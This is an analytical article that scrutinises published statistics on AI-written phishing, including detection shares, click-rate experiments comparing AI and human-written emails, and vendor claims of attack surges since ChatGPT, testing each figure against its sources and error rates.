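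In the formula, the observed share always lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. A method that rarely flags human writing can therefore produce a figure of 82.6% only if it catches at least 82.6% of AI emails, including short ones and those whose writers tried to hide their use of AI. That would be an impressive detector, and a security company would have good reason to publish its test results.

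KnowBe4 could probably settle much of this. Its October 2025 report includes statistics on phishing emails from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the company still has enough of those emails, it could run its method on them and publish the share it flags as AI. A result of 5% would make the 82.6% much more credible. If the method flagged 75%, the true share for the winter of 2024–25 would be nearer 38%, again assuming 95% sensitivity.

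### A test on emails from before ChatGPT

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago ran this kind of test with the email security company Barracuda in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). They analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They treated emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, so any of these that a detector flagged was almost certainly a false positive. They also had language models write a varied set of emails to check whether the detectors recognised AI text.

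They ran three detection methods, all of which showed a steady rise in AI-generated emails after ChatGPT's release. They based their main estimate on the most precise method, which classified about 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise emails as AI-generated by April 2025. They described both figures as conservative minimums.

A detector with few false alarms tends to underestimate the share of AI-written emails, because the AI emails it misses usually outnumber the human emails it wrongly flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 1% of human emails and 80% of AI emails. If it flags 51% of spam, correcting for both kinds of error gives a true share of about 63%.

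Neither percentage is a share of phishing emails. Spam includes advertising and other bulk mail that doesn't try to steal anything, and business email compromise is a narrow type of fraud. Both percentages also cover only emails that Barracuda caught. The title *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) is misleading on this point, since mail that a filter catches does not normally reach the inbox. If AI helps some emails get past filters, as Barracuda suspects, those emails are missing from the data.

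The false-positive rate could also have risen between 2022 and 2025. People now read a lot of chatbot prose and may have begun to write like it, and new kinds of scam use new vocabulary. Either change could make a detector flag more human emails. But the effect would have to be very large to account for a rise to 51%, and far larger for spam than for business email compromise.

Barracuda attributed the gap between the two categories to precision, because a fraudster who asks a finance chief for a wire transfer picks the target carefully and sends few emails, so automation saves less work. The detector may also account for some of the gap, since these requests are sometimes only a line or two long, leaving it little text to analyze.

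The researchers also found that the emails the detector labelled as AI-generated were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the others, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording worked best. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Wei Hao, the lead author, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". These findings don't show whether better-written emails fool more people.

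Barracuda sells email security, so, like KnowBe4, it has a commercial interest in a high number. The joint study deserves more trust because the researchers described how they measured the detectors' errors, and the ACM Internet Measurement Conference, a leading venue for research on internet data, accepted their paper. Their result of 14% for one of the costliest kinds of email fraud also doesn't serve Barracuda's interest in a high number.

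### Hoxhunt's jump in December 2025

Hoxhunt's data instead comes from emails that its customers' employees report as suspicious, so it includes only emails that got past a filter and that a person then noticed. It would not include an AI-written email convincing enough to fool everyone.

Cartier reported in *AI Phishing Attacks* that in early 2025 AI had "fully crafted" between 0.7% and 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails. He thought AI had probably helped with some other campaigns, but considered such help almost impossible to track. Hoxhunt's figures therefore exclude emails that a chatbot only corrected, which KnowBe4 would count. This much stricter definition alone could explain much of the gap between 4.7% and 82.6%.

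A year later, Baker and Cartier (2026) reported in *Phishing Trends Report* that AI had accounted for under 5% of reported phishing emails in each of the first 11 months of 2025. The share of sampled emails with signs of AI then rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, before falling to 40% in January 2026. They now used a broader definition, which covered any "indicators of AI assistance" in the email or on the page it linked to.

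Some of the indicators Baker and Cartier listed were in the emails' underlying code, which contained tidy descriptive comments and labels such as "Main Content". Recipients don't see these, but language models often add them. The visible indicators were emojis next to the requested action, buttons with rounded corners, highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and polished, formal language. The comments in the code are fairly good evidence. The visual signs are weaker, since human designers also use rounded corners, and Baker and Cartier did not report how many emails had only the weaker signs. They described the emails as "possibly" the work of generative AI.

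SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) presented the surge as a finding from a report based on millions of phishing emails. But the AI shares come from monthly samples, and Baker and Cartier did not give their sizes, except to say that November's was smaller than the other two. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the surge. If 56% of emails had shown these signs in November too, a random sample of just 50 would almost never have contained only two such emails.

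False positives don't explain the jump well either. If the indicators had often flagged human-made phishing, the share could not have stayed below 5% in the months before the jump. Even if every email flagged in November was a false alarm, correcting for that 4% false-positive rate would leave a true share of at least 54% in December. This assumes that Hoxhunt applied the same indicators in both months and that human-made templates did not suddenly start to look like AI-made ones.

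A single phishing kit is harder to rule out. Kits are ready-made packages of email templates and fake login pages that developers sell to other criminals. If a developer uses a chatbot to design a template, every email sent with it will contain the same comments, boxes and emojis. Thousands of emails can then count as AI-assisted because of one chatbot session, even if none of the senders used AI.

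Such a kit would have to account for more than half of the phishing emails that Hoxhunt's users reported in December. Suppose they reported 1,000 in November, 40 of them with signs of AI. If all other phishing stayed the same, a new kit would have to add about 1,180 emails to bring the share with signs of AI to 56%. Alternatively, a kit that already produced about half of all the emails could have switched to AI-made templates.

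Several of Hoxhunt's observations are consistent with the emails having a common origin. Baker and Cartier wrote that the most common sign was generic templates, which had the same design whichever company they imitated, with brand colours and sometimes a logo added. Some emails still contained placeholders such as "##victimdomain##", which software had failed to replace with the target's details. The jump came within a month, over the holidays, and had partly reversed by January. Baker and Cartier also wrote that cheap, established kits had dominated phishing until the end of 2025, so an update to one or two of them could have had a large effect.

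Other observations point to more than one source. The emails included fake prizes (18.6%), messages from banks and other financial companies (13.1%), invoices (8.3%) and notices from personnel departments (8.2%), although one kit can include all of these. Popular chatbots have a recognisable style, so unconnected criminals who ask for "a professional email template" may get similar boxes and emojis. Hoxhunt could help separate these explanations by publishing how many distinct templates, sending systems and targeted organisations the 56% included. A few popular kits, or many users of the same few chatbots, seem more likely than one kit with over half the market, but the published data fit all three.

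### What can be said for 2025 and 2026

The measurements for 2025 differ so much partly because they describe different emails and different kinds of AI use:

| Source | Emails examined | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4 | Phishing that Defend detected, September 2024 to February 2025 | "Some use of AI", method unpublished | 82.6% |
| Cartier | Malicious emails that employees reported, early 2025 | Emails "fully crafted" by AI | 0.7–4.7% |
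| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected, April 2025 | AI-generated text | At least about 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected, April 2025 | AI-generated text | At least about 14% |
| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that employees reported, December 2025 | Signs of AI in the email or linked page | 56% |

These results can all be true at once. If a criminal has a chatbot correct the English in an old template, the resulting email involves "some use of AI" and a detector may flag its text, but its code has none of the tell-tale comments. In early 2025, such light use may have been common while emails made entirely by AI were still rare.

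The best evidence for the first half of 2025 suggests that AI generated about half or more of the spam that one large filter caught, and a much smaller share of business email compromise. No comparable estimate exists for phishing as a whole, and the true share of phishing emails with any AI involvement could have been 30% or 80%. A writer who needs a number for that period can use the Barracuda figures if they name the type of email, but the 82.6% isn't a measurement of how many phishing emails AI wrote.

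There is less evidence for 2026, but it suggests that AI plays a larger role. Hoxhunt's 40% in January is about ten times its November share, and it doesn't count AI that criminals used for research or coding. KnowBe4's 86% covers the six months to March but has the same unknown error rates as the 82.6%. When Cartier updated his article in November 2026, he wrote that AI campaigns "now make up close to half of all reported attacks", but he cited the report from the previous winter, so the page contains no measurement from later in the year. Chatbots are now so cheap and widely used that most phishing emails may well involve AI at some stage. Hoxhunt's figures support the narrower claim that, by January 2026, a large minority of the phishing emails its users reported showed visible signs of AI.

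## Do AI-written phishing emails fool more people?

AI-written phishing emails worked about as well as emails by skilled people in trials that compared the two directly, and slightly better in Hoxhunt's March 2025 test. People often quote a much bigger gap, with 54% of recipients clicking on AI phishing and 12% on ordinary phishing. Those numbers come from an experiment with 101 people, in which an email by human experts also reached 54%.

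### Where 54% and 12% come from

A click rate is the share of recipients who click the link in a real or simulated phishing email. An AI-assisted research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presents the 54% and 12% as results of testing across enterprise environments. The same figures appear in an earlier, better-known publication and can be traced from there to a university experiment.

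Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI-automated phishing emails achieved 54% click rates "compared to 12% for standard attempts", a 4.5-fold increase. Microsoft described no measurement of its own, though readers could easily assume it had made one because it screens about five billion emails a day. A note two sentences later cites a November 2024 preprint, a paper released before peer review, which is listed in the references at the back.

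Other writers then changed what the 12% stood for. PC Gamer's headline said "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones". The email company Paubox wrote that Microsoft's report had "measured" the 54%, and that the 12% was for messages "written manually". Both wordings imply that AI-written emails fooled more people than human-written ones, but the experiment did not find this.

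### What the experiment compared

The preprint is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. The researchers recruited participants through flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told people to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that these would be simulated phishing or that anyone would track their clicks. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

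| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One adapted spam email for everyone | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | One email for everyone, aimed at students and researchers | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI | A separate email for each person, researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person correcting the research or text where needed | 14 of 25 (56%) |

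The paper gives percentages, and these counts are the ones that fit them and add up to 101.

The 4.5-fold gap therefore compares tailored emails with a generic one. Human experts achieved the same increase over the control group without AI.

The control email was less convincing than the label "generic" suggests. The researchers started from spam in their own inboxes and toned it down until email filters let it through. The resulting email advertised a $320 research workshop starting on 1 February 2024, although the sample emails from the other groups had deadlines in November 2024. The experts' email invited students to work as research assistants, and the AI's sample email proposed a research collaboration. A student would probably find either more attractive than paying for a workshop that had apparently started months earlier, so the offer may explain as much of the difference in clicks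 as the tailoring does.

The comparison between AI and the experts was also uneven. The AI tool looked up each person's projects, interests and colleagues, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. Experts who researched every target might have done better. But a mistake may have helped the experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link ran on to the end of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version. Without the mistake, the AI emails might have had a higher click rate than the experts' emails.

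The experiment provides better evidence about cost. Doing the AI's work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for roughly four cents. That substantially helps a criminal who wants to send thousands of individually tailored emails, even if each email is no more persuasive than an expert's.

Microsoft also repeated the estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The figure comes from an economic model, not from data on criminals' earnings. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate marketing. Depending on the rate, a phisher on Russian wages would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to recover the cost of developing the tool.

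### What about 25 people can establish

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a result could vary by chance. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, the simplest formula is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The AI emails drew clicks from 14 of 26 people, or 54%. The 95% confidence interval for the true click rate is 35% to 73%, or 35% to 71% using the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small groups.

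The control group's Wilson interval is 4% to 29%. It doesn't overlap with the AI group's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. The ratio of clicks was 14 to 3, or about 4.7 (Microsoft's 4.5 comes from the rounded percentages). If one more person in the control group had clicked, the ratio would have been 3.5, and if one fewer had, it would have been 7.

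The comparison between AI and human experts is even weaker. The data are compatible with the AI emails being anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse than the experts' to about 26 points better. The researchers wrote that AI performed "on par with human experts", but they had only failed to find a difference, which doesn't show that the two are equal. Narrowing the uncertainty to five points either way would take about 770 people per group.

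The researchers planned for 100 to 125 participants because they expected a large effect, and that was enough for the comparison with the control group. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few participants to compare different AI models. They also described the control as "generic phishing", which is clearer than Microsoft's "standard attempts".

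### Hoxhunt's 24% lead

Sample size is much less of a problem in Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). The company sends simulated phishing emails to its customers' employees as training. Since 2023, it has compared emails written by AI with emails written by its red team, human specialists who imitate attackers.

| Round | AI click rate | Human click rate | Absolute difference | Relative difference, as Hoxhunt reported it |
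|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | −1.3 points | −31% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | −0.2 points | −10% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | +0.53 points | +24% |

The last two columns describe the same results. The absolute difference is one rate minus the other, in percentage points, and the relative difference is that gap as a percentage of the starting rate. In March 2025, 1,000 AI emails would have produced about 28 clicks and 1,000 human emails about 23. Those five or so extra clicks are a 24% increase because the human emails produced so few. If the human rate had been 50%, a 24% increase would have meant 120 extra clicks per 1,000 emails.

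Relative figures also depend on which side is the baseline. In 2023 the AI emails got 31% fewer clicks than the human ones, so the human emails got 45% more. Security Magazine wrote that people were "outperforming AI by 69%", but 69% is the AI emails' click rate as a percentage of the human emails' rate.

Hoxhunt summed up the series as a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans, counting from 31% behind in 2023 to 24% ahead in 2025. But the click rate for AI emails fell slightly over that period. AI overtook the red team because the click rate for human-written emails fell by almost half.

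Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* argues that these absolute rates deserve attention too. It attributes the fall from 4.2% to 2.25% to people becoming almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing, and notes that everyone in the data had been through Hoxhunt's training. That explanation is plausible, but the red team's later emails may also have been less convincing, or the mix of recipients may have changed.

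Hoxhunt considered the absolute rates less informative because its method had changed. In 2023 it gave ChatGPT a single prompt, whereas the later rounds used an AI agent that had details such as the recipient's role and country. But that change also affects the 55%, which compares the first round with the last. The two later rounds are easier to compare, and between them the AI click rate rose from 2.1% to 2.78% while the human rate barely moved, which suggests that the agent improved.

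Chance is unlikely to explain that rise, because Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI emails in each of the two rounds, and the margin of error around 2.78% is only about 0.12 percentage points either way. But Hoxhunt did not report how many human-written emails it sent in those rounds, or whether it assigned recipients at random. The agent also improved attacks that people had written, as well as writing new ones, so some of the "AI" clicks were on emails that people had first drafted.

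Hoxhunt sells the agent as part of its training product, so it benefits if AI phishing looks dangerous and its own AI looks capable. But it also published two rounds in which its AI lost.

### Nine thousand employees and six emails

An earlier workplace trial isolated the effect of the writing better. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large university. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's organisation, usually one an attacker has taken over. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same prompts. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

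| Email | Clicked on GPT-4's version | Clicked on the professional's version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks for professional development details | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Reservations for solar eclipse glasses | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Offer of remote work | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 12.2% | 10.9% |

Only the eclipse emails showed a difference that chance would not readily explain. For all three together, the difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 2.5. Bethany and colleagues marked this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the 1.96 that a standard two-sided test requires.

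The story in the email affected clicks far more than whether a human or AI wrote it. The supervisor's request got about 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer, a ratio close to Microsoft's 4.5. Human and AI writers contributed equally to both groups of emails. A study whose AI and comparison emails tell different stories can therefore produce a gap of this size even if AI is no more persuasive.

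The trial's weakness is that it tested too few emails. With thousands of recipients, it can show that GPT-4's eclipse message beat this professional's, but not how GPT-4 would do against professionals in general. The control group in Heiding and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since all 26 people in it received the same email.

### Why click rates range from 3% to 54%

AI-written emails got 54% of people to click in one experiment and under 3% in another. Much of that difference is due to who the participants were. Those in the first experiment were university volunteers who had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers their affiliation and field. The AI tool used those details to find out more about them, and they then received offers related to their work. An attacker could often find the same information, but the attacker's targets would not have agreed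 to be contacted.

Employees on Hoxhunt's platform know that their employer tests them and get regular practice at spotting simulated attacks. The 2023 round covered 53,127 people, and Security Magazine reported click rates of more than 14% among less trained users and between 2% and 4% among experienced ones. That gap is several times larger than any difference Hoxhunt has found between AI and human writers. Training may not explain all of it, since people who stay in a programme longer could differ in other ways.

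A rate of 54% is therefore probably too high for employees in general, and 2.78% is probably too low for people without such training. Comparisons within a trial are more useful than either rate alone, but they can also depend on who takes part. In November 2024, Hoxhunt's AI emails fooled novices more often than the human-written emails did, but fooled people with more than six months of training less often. Osterman Research suggested repeating the study with people who had taken conventional security courses, for comparison.

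Clicks also measure only one step of an attack. At the university, 12.2% of employees clicked on GPT-4's emails, but 5.4% went on to enter data, which is when a real attacker would have obtained a password. The simulated emails also bypassed the filters that normally block most phishing, so the trial could not measure whether better writing helps an email reach the inbox.

### Newer studies

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of personalised phishing, measured people's opinions of emails rather than whether they clicked. One group of participants judged three AI-written emails and another judged three real phishing emails, with harmless messages mixed in for both. The researchers did not measure how well the emails worked on the people they targeted because of "substantial ethical concerns". Their method can show whether an email looks suspicious to someone who is asked to judge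 it, but a busy employee may never consider whether an email is suspicious.

Larger experiments have followed the one that produced the 54% figure. Heiding and colleagues cite one by Weinz and colleagues (2025), which tested traditional, QR-code and AI-written phishing on employees of three organisations. Microsoft's comparison uses only the 101 university participants, and its AI-written emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. Today's models are far more capable and may well write more persuasive phishing emails, but the 4.5-fold ratio doesn't measure how much more persuasive.

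## Have attacks multiplied since ChatGPT?

Phishing websites have not multiplied since ChatGPT appeared. The best-known public count was 21% lower in spring 2026 than in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The often-repeated 1,265% rise in phishing emails comes from one company's detections over a single year, and its link to ChatGPT is inferred from timing. The evidence is better for a sharp rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026, although only some of it ties the attacks to AI.

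### The origin of the 1,265%

SlashNext, which sells email and messaging security, announced the 1,265% figure on 30 October 2023. It had analysed threats in email, on phones and in web browsers from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. In its press release, SlashNext describes the figure as an increase in "phishing emails" in one place and in "phishing messages", which could include texts, in another.

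ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two months into the starting quarter. SlashNext did not claim to have found AI-written text in the additional messages. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said the company knew from its research that criminals used tools like ChatGPT to write phishing messages, and that a rise of over 1,000% in the same period was "not a coincidence". But anything else that changed that year, including at SlashNext, would fit the timing equally well.

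BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch* attributed the figure to "a new survey of over 300 cybersecurity professionals". SlashNext did run such a survey, but used it for other findings, such as the share of respondents who had been targets of phishing (77%). The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) more carefully called the increase "reported", but also wrote that researchers had "associated" it with tools such as ChatGPT, which sounds like the result of an analysis.

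SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 attacks a day, but not the number at the start or end of the year. We can roughly estimate the starting level if we assume that the 1,265% increase compares the first quarter with the last, that it counts the same thing as the daily average, and that the two middle quarters fell somewhere in between. If the first quarter had *x* attacks a day, the last had 13.65*x*, and the four quarters must average 31,000. That puts *x* between about 3,000 and 7,400.

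SlashNext's starting point of 31,000 attacks a day is very low. Vade, another email security company, detected 278.3 million unique phishing emails in the same quarter, or about 3 million a day, according to BetaNews' *Phishing up 36 percent in the last quarter of 2022* (2023). Vade's total was 36% higher than in the previous quarter, so phishing was not unusually low at the time. Osterman Research calculated that if SlashNext could see 1% of the world's email, those attacks would be about nine in every million messages.

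The figure is also hard to reconcile with the company's previous annual report. SlashNext (2022) found more than 255 million attacks in six months of 2022, or about 1.4 million a day. If "attack" had meant the same thing in both reports, phishing would have fallen by 98% in the period when SlashNext said it had risen almost fourteenfold. The company may have counted every malicious message or link in 2022 and only distinct attacks in 2023, but it didn't define the word in either press release.

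The mix of threats changed as well. In 2022, 76% of the threats SlashNext found were targeted attempts to steal login details. In 2023, 68% of the phishing emails were text-based business email compromise. Criminals may have changed their methods, or SlashNext may have become better at recognising fraud that contains only text.

### Do SlashNext's figures fit together?

Seven months later, SlashNext's *Alarming spike in phishing, BEC and other message-based attacks* (2024) added three percentages. The table also shows each increase as a factor so that readers can combine them.

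| Period, as SlashNext described it | Announced | Increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the fourth quarter of 2022 | October 2023 | 1,265% | 13.65 |
| "The prior 12 months" | May 2024 | 856% | 9.56 |
| The last six months | May 2024 | 341% | 4.41 |
| Since the launch of ChatGPT | May 2024 | 4,151% | 42.51 |

A 13.65-fold increase followed by a 4.41-fold increase makes about 60-fold, or 5,920%, well above the 4,151% that SlashNext announced. The three figures from May 2024 are consistent with each other, since 9.56 × 4.41 is 42.2, and a 4,151% increase is about 42.5-fold. SlashNext therefore seems to have replaced its 1,265% figure with 856% for roughly the same year, without mentioning the change in its press release.

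Different time windows could explain the whole discrepancy. According to MediaPost's *AI Phishing Bait* (2024), the six months ended in March 2024, so they began when the earlier year ended. But SlashNext may have changed the baseline. In October 2023 it used the fourth quarter of 2022, while "since the launch of ChatGPT" could mean it used December 2022. Phishing often rises before the holidays, and Vade's count jumped 260% that December. If SlashNext's December count was 42% above its average for the quarter, using December as the baseline would reduce the 60-fold increase to 42.5-fold and the 1,265% to about 864%, close to the new 856%.

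A change in categories could also explain the mismatch. The May 2024 figures include QR codes and threats in messaging apps, whereas SlashNext described the 1,265% as a rise in emails. So the mismatch doesn't prove that SlashNext made an error. But the choice of starting month or category can evidently change the figure by 400 percentage points, and anyone who quotes the 1,265% is relying on a choice that SlashNext didn't explain.

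News sites described these figures in other ways. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI services have driven a huge surge in phishing attacks* (2024) described the 856% as the increase over the last 12 months, which would include the six months covered by the 341%. SlashNext had written that the 341% came "on top of" the 856%, so the two periods should not overlap. BetaNews' *Malicious emails increase over 300 percent* described the 341% as a rise in emails alone.

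The 341% increase is much larger than the increases SlashNext gave for the main types of attack. Over the same six months, attempts to steal login details rose 217% and business email compromise rose 29%. If business email compromise still made up 68% of the total at the start, all other attacks combined would have had to grow elevenfold to produce the overall increase. Attempts to steal login details grew only about threefold, so other types must have grown even faster. QR code attacks may be one of these, since they made up 11% of malicious emails by then. Such steep growth is easiest to explain if SlashNext had previously counted few or none of these attacks.

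SlashNext reported that email threats increased by another 202% in the second half of 2024, according to Channel Futures' *SlashNext*. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted the company's field chief technology officer as calling growth in that half-year "more gradual", although a 202% increase means that the number tripled. Compounding this with the earlier 4,151% increase gives about 128 times as many attacks at the end of 2024 as when ChatGPT came out, even with no growth between April and June.

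Other vendors recorded nothing like this. Trend Micro blocked over 45 million high-risk emails in 2023 and almost 57 million in 2024, a rise of 27%, according to its *Email Threat Landscape Report*. The company acknowledged that the rise may partly reflect stronger defences.

### The public count of phishing sites

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association whose members include banks, security companies and government agencies, has published comparable counts since before ChatGPT's release. It counts unique phishing websites reported by its members and the public, and calls each site an attack. The table uses figures from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* (2023) and the editions for the 3rd Quarter 2023, 4th Quarter 2023, 1st Quarter 2025, 4th Quarter 2025 and 2nd Quarter 2026. The figure for the first quarter of 2024 is that year's total minus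 the other three quarters.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 1,270,883 | 1,350,037 |
| 2023 | 1,624,144 | 1,286,208 | 999,956 | 1,077,501 |
| 2024 | about 960,000 | 877,536 | 932,923 | 989,123 |
| 2025 | 1,003,924 | 1,130,393 | 892,494 | 853,244 |
| 2026 | 971,181 | 1,069,681 | – | – |

APWG's count of phishing sites fell by 26% between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, the same period in which SlashNext reported a 1,265% increase. Two weeks after SlashNext's announcement, APWG published its report under the headline "Phishing Drops from Record High". The record was set in the first quarter of 2023, when there were 20% more sites than in the quarter of ChatGPT's release, so someone who stopped counting then could have reported a surge after ChatGPT.

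The fall had a cause unrelated to AI. A company called Freenom had been giving away website addresses, and criminals had used them for 14% of all phishing attacks worldwide. Freenom stopped accepting free registrations in January 2023, and phishers used up their remaining addresses by the middle of the year. AI could have increased phishing at the same time without reversing the overall decline. The count has risen recently, and in June 2026 it was the highest since April 2023.

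APWG counts websites, so its figures don't measure how many emails criminals send. If AI lets a criminal send ten times as many emails that lead to the same fake login page, APWG still counts one attack. It also leaves out business email compromise that only asks the recipient to transfer money. SlashNext could therefore have seen more malicious emails while the number of sites fell, although this doesn't make its percentage easier to check.

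APWG also counts unique subject lines, which should increase if criminals use AI to vary their emails. It counted about 253,000 in the last quarter of 2022, 94,000 in the third quarter of 2023 and 84,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But the count has become less reliable because some email systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG.

Another public series, the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, combines several lists of reported phishing. It counts 1,677,226 reports from November 2022 to January 2023, the three months around ChatGPT's release. It counts 2,198,814 from May to July 2026, which is 31% more than around the release, but only 1,536,540 from February to April 2026, which is 8% fewer. Neither comparison suggests an increase close to fourteenfold.

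McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity’s new hook* reports that the number of detected phishing sites has risen 138% since ChatGPT's release. Its chart, credited to the security company Proofpoint, shows about 2 million sites in 2022 and nearly 5 million in 2023. APWG also counted almost 5 million in 2023, but its 2022 count was 4.7 million, so its increase was 6%. McKinsey's chart may combine two data series that aren't comparable.

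### How a count grows without more attacks

New customers, better detection and wider definitions can together greatly inflate a security company's attack count, because their effects multiply. Suppose a company's customer base triples, its filter improves from catching 50% of attacks to 90%, and it starts counting attacks sent by text message and QR code, which doubles the count. Its total rises by a factor of 3 × 1.8 × 2 = 10.8, or 980%, even though each customer receives as many attacks as before. If the count in the starting month was also 20% below normal, the increase becomes 1,250%.

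There is no proof that SlashNext's figure arose this way, but there are signs that the company and its product were changing. Harr said in the October 2023 press release that SlashNext had seen "a significant uptick" in customers looking for protection on phones and across several channels. Over the previous year the company had also gone from describing its detection technology as "AI" to describing it as "Generative AI". The new wording may have been only marketing, but a new detector could find attacks that the old one had missed.

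Vendors could remove most of these distortions. They could report attacks per 1,000 mailboxes, count only customers they had throughout the period, and run the current detector on stored emails from the starting period. They could also publish every month's count, so readers could see whether the comparison started from an unusually quiet month.

A single gang can also cause much of the increase in one type of attack. Fortra, an APWG member that tracks business email compromise, saw attacks seeking wire transfers rise 136% in the last quarter of 2025 and 88% in the second quarter of 2026. It attributed the first increase, and much of the second, to a group called Scripted Sparrow, which sends up to 6 million emails a month with fake invoices for executive coaching. Accounts departments do face more attacks as a result, but the increases don't show that criminals in general became more active.

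Percentages can be especially misleading when a category is small. ZeroFox, another APWG member, recorded a 571% increase in threats in advertisements on Meta's platforms between the first and second quarters of 2026. APWG warned that ZeroFox's percentages were "growth rates, not the number of incidents", so the increase may have started from just a few advertisements. APWG's own count of phishing sites rose by 10% in the same quarter.

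### What counts as an attack per day

Daily attack totals differ widely because companies count different events. Suppose a criminal scans 1,000 computers, tries 5,000 passwords on the login pages found, and gets into two accounts. A company could report 1,000 attacks if it counts scans, 4,998 if it counts blocked logins, or two if it counts intrusions. AI or other automation could multiply the scans and password guesses without producing another intrusion.

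One of the largest daily figures comes from the cloud company Cloudflare, whose *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023) cites the 112 billion threats that the company's network blocks every day. But Cloudflare processed only about 13 billion emails in the year the report covers. Even if all of them had been malicious, they would equal less than three hours of blocked threats. Nearly all of the 112 billion must therefore be something other than phishing emails, such as unwanted requests to websites, and a single automated attack can send millions of those.

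Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) uses a unit closer to what most readers would imagine. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats in the second quarter of 2026, or 84 million a day. One campaign it described reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, so even with this unit one criminal operation can add tens of thousands to the total. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) put the total in its headline, though the monthly figures fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

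The table converts totals from longer periods to daily averages where necessary.

| Source | Per day | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | 112 billion | "Threats" that its network blocked |
| Microsoft, April–June 2026 | 84 million | Phishing threats in email |
| Vade, October–December 2022 | 3 million | Unique phishing emails |
| SlashNext, 2022 | 1.4 million | "Attacks" in email, on phones and in browsers |
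| SlashNext, 2022–23 | 31,000 | "Phishing attacks" |
| APWG, April–June 2026 | 12,000 | Unique phishing sites |

These numbers could all be correct, but comparing any two of them would be meaningless. A rise in one company's number over time can be informative if the company keeps its unit and coverage the same. The size of the number is a poor measure of danger, because blocked scans do the target almost no harm and a single successful intrusion can shut down a hospital.

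Small changes in wording can make ordinary activity look like attacks. Mimecast, an email security company, found an average of 2.7 million emails a day with QR codes attached between October 2024 and March 2025, and 1.7 million unique malicious QR codes over the same six months. APWG published both figures, but wrote in its summary that criminals are sending "millions of emails each day" with QR codes. Legitimate businesses also attach QR codes to emails, and APWG does not specify how many of the 2.7 million were malicious.

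### A fifteenfold rise in 2026

In device-code phishing, the victim enters a code from the attacker on a real Microsoft login page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports a newer vendor figure for these attacks. The security company Huntress saw 1,380% more of them (nearly 15 times as many) in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose by a factor of about 22, because the 2026 period is two months shorter.

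The 1,380% figure covers all device-code attacks that Huntress saw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Huntress inferred that attackers used AI mainly because no two phishing messages were identical across hundreds of incidents. As with KnowBe4's polymorphic emails, this variation is only weak evidence of AI. Huntress also linked much of the activity to phishing kits that criminals rent by subscription, and some of these kits include AI tools.

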